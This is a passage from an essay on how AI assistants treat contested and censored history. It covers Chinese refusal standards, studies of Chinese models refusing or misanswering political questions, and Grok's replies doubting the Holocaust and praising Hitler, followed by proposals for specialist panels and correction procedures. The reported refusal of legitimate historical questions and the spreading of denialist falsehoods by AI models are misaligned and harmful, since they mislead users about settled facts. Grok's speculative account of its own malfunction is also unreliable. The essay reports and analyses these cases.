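In China the state sets the answer more directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test for this. They need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. They also need 500 questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and heroes. The model can refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't meet the standard by having it refuse to discuss history at all.

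For a paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics, many about subjects that the state censors, to Chinese and American models in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether that was deliberate, because censors have removed so much about Liu from the Chinese internet that the model may have had too little to learn from.

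The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. This assessment comes from a rival government, but it is consistent with Pan and Xu's work and NewsGuard's August 2026 test. These tests mostly cover politics and current affairs, so they don't give a separate error rate for historical events.

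An AI assistant that refuses to discuss the killings of June 1989 in Beijing hides that historians agree more on some points than on others. It is settled that the army shot civilians. Estimates of the dead range from the roughly 300 that Chinese officials admitted, soldiers included, to several thousand, and historians can't narrow the range much while the archives stay closed. A good answer would state the shootings as fact and say that the death toll is uncertain because evidence is missing.

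Developers elsewhere can retrain a model whose weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions about Tiananmen. Perplexity had trained it on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, which the company's experts had chosen. Models built outside China are affected too. Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from Chinese state media in widely used training data, and that Western chatbots described Chinese institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

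### Laws about the past

In Germany, publicly denying or playing down the Nazi genocide can bring up to five years in prison. In France, the Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to contest the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged. Such laws rarely constrain an accurate assistant, because they forbid a claim that no competent historian makes. They matter mostly when a user asks the assistant to write the false claim, perhaps as dialogue for a novel. German law exempts art, research, teaching and reporting on history, so an assistant can explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong.

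Courts have been more careful about punishing denial of events other than the Holocaust. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying the Armenian genocide. Switzerland convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek for calling that genocide an "international lie", but in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The judges did not rule on whether the killings were genocide. Most genocide scholars accept the term, so an assistant shouldn't treat the absence of a ban as a sign that historians are divided.

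Laws that protect an official history are harder to reconcile with honest answers. In 2016 a Russian court fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, 200,000 roubles for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly invaded Poland in 1939. Historians regard it as settled that the two governments secretly agreed that August to divide the country, though one can quibble with "jointly" because the Soviet army crossed the border 16 days after the German one. Since 2021 Russia has also banned publicly equating the Soviet role in the war with Nazi Germany's. China punishes insults to heroes and martyrs, and in 2022 it jailed the journalist Luo Changping for seven months for mocking soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War.

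Democracies have written such laws too. In 2018 Poland made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes. It withdrew the criminal penalties within months, after protests from Israel and the United States. A Ukrainian law of 2006 declares the famine of 1932–33 a genocide and makes it unlawful to deny this publicly, but sets no penalty. An assistant in Kyiv that fairly reported Davies and Wheatcroft's doubts about whether the famine was intentional would be describing a live scholarly dispute, but someone who read the law broadly could still accuse it of denial.

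A developer facing a law like Russia's can answer accurately and risk prosecution, withdraw from the country, refuse the question, or give the official version. Presenting the official version as the historians' conclusion is the worst of these, because the user can't tell that anything is missing. If the company stays and complies, its assistant should at least say that local law limits the answer. OpenAI promised in 2025 to be open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour because of local laws, especially where they affect human rights. It also ruled out adapting ChatGPT to a region in ways that override any rules above its lowest level. This restriction protects objectivity, but it has an exception for legal compliance.

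### Grok and the Holocaust

In May 2025 a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok replied that mainstream sources claim about 6 million, but that it was sceptical of the figure without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Primary evidence is abundant and includes German deportation lists, the killing squads' own reports, and prewar and postwar censuses. Historians' estimates run from Raul Hilberg's 5.1 million to just over 6 million. Grok treated ordinary uncertainty about the total as a reason to doubt the whole account, which is a familiar tactic among Holocaust deniers.

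The day before, Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing the instructions. When users challenged Grok about its Holocaust answer, its replies attributed that answer to the same change. That may be right, but an assistant's account of its own malfunction is weak evidence because it is usually a guess based on news reports.

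On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "horrific behavior". It said an update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, partly for insulting Atatürk, the founder of the republic, whose memory a 1951 law protects. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission.

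The most serious Holocaust case came in November 2025, when Grok replied in French to a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. It wrote that the plans of the crematoria at Auschwitz showed rooms designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass executions, and that laws and a cultural taboo had kept people from re-examining the subject. The reply stayed up about three days and drew more than a million views. After the Auschwitz Memorial objected, Grok acknowledged that the claim was false. French ministers reported the reply to prosecutors, and two human rights groups filed complaints. The Paris prosecutor added Holocaust denial to an existing investigation of X, and in February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices.

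In each case somebody outside the company noticed first. French law let prosecutors act, but only after a million views. Publishing the instructions helped outsiders see what had changed in July, though it didn't prevent the November post. xAI's advice to be sceptical of mainstream authority may have contributed to the May answer, but without access to the model nobody can separate its effect from the effects of training or the posts Grok was reading.

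### Sharing the decision

In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel complains that Anthropic's constitution for Claude is "about vibes, not rights" and argues for outside oversight. Nossel is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. The board offers a small precedent for outside oversight of historical claims. In 2024 it overturned Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram post that used a cartoon character to spread Holocaust denial. Users had reported the post several times without success before one of them appealed.

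Developers have also consulted the public. Anthropic (2023) invited Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model, which produced 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes and a constitution of 75 principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and concedes that these studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives. The public can reasonably help decide how an assistant should treat disputed questions, but is less well placed to decide which questions are disputed. One principle from Anthropic's exercise favours balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, and a model that applied it to Kyshtym would create false balance.

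Specialists could supply the grades. Developers can recruit them in large numbers, as OpenAI did when 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped write the marking criteria for HealthBench, its 2025 test of health answers. If five specialists each graded four claims about each of the 500 events in HistoricalMisinfo, they would make 10,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of work, which a large developer could easily afford. Most of the questions people ask would still fall outside the set, but developers could use it to test how well a model grades the rest.

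Choosing the panel is the hard part. If the developer appoints it, critics will complain, as they did about the Jesus Seminar, that a self-selected group is speaking for the profession. If national bodies of historians nominate the members, governments that control those bodies will control some of the votes. At Luzgin's trial, a dean of history testified that the text Luzgin had reposted departed from the internationally accepted position. A panel would be more credible if it drew members from several countries, published their names and funding, and printed signed dissents, as Metzger's companion to the *Greek New Testament* does. Tucker's conditions apply to the panel as much as to the historians it reports on, so members whose careers depend on one government's approval shouldn't be able to decide a grade about that government.

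Publishing the source for each grade costs less and needs no panel. A link to a dated review such as Mombauer's would show readers that a grade doesn't rest on the company's preference. This works only where such a review exists, and developers can find reviews in English more easily than those in Ukrainian or Turkish. Still, a wrong grade is easier to correct when its source is visible.

Users also need a way to challenge a grade. European data protection law lets living people demand the correction of false statements about themselves, but it gives nobody a similar right over statements about the events of 1914. The reporting channel that Vought requires is open to federal staff, who use it to report breaches of two broad principles, so a complaint can easily depend on politics. The IPCC has a better model, a formal procedure for reporting and correcting possible errors, which it adopted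 in 2011 after it had to withdraw a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

Organised groups would certainly use such a procedure, as the campaigns over Wikipedia's article on Gaza suggest. A developer could reduce the pressure by ignoring the number of complaints, requiring each one to cite a document or a specialist's work that was not considered in setting the grade, and publishing the complaint with its reply. Under that rule, Gordon-Reed's readers could have challenged "most historians reject this" in 1997 with a list of the dates when Jefferson was at Monticello. A denier could also file a complaint, and would get a public answer listing the evidence. The developer would still make the final decision unless it agreed to be bound by someone else's, which none of the four companies has done for history.
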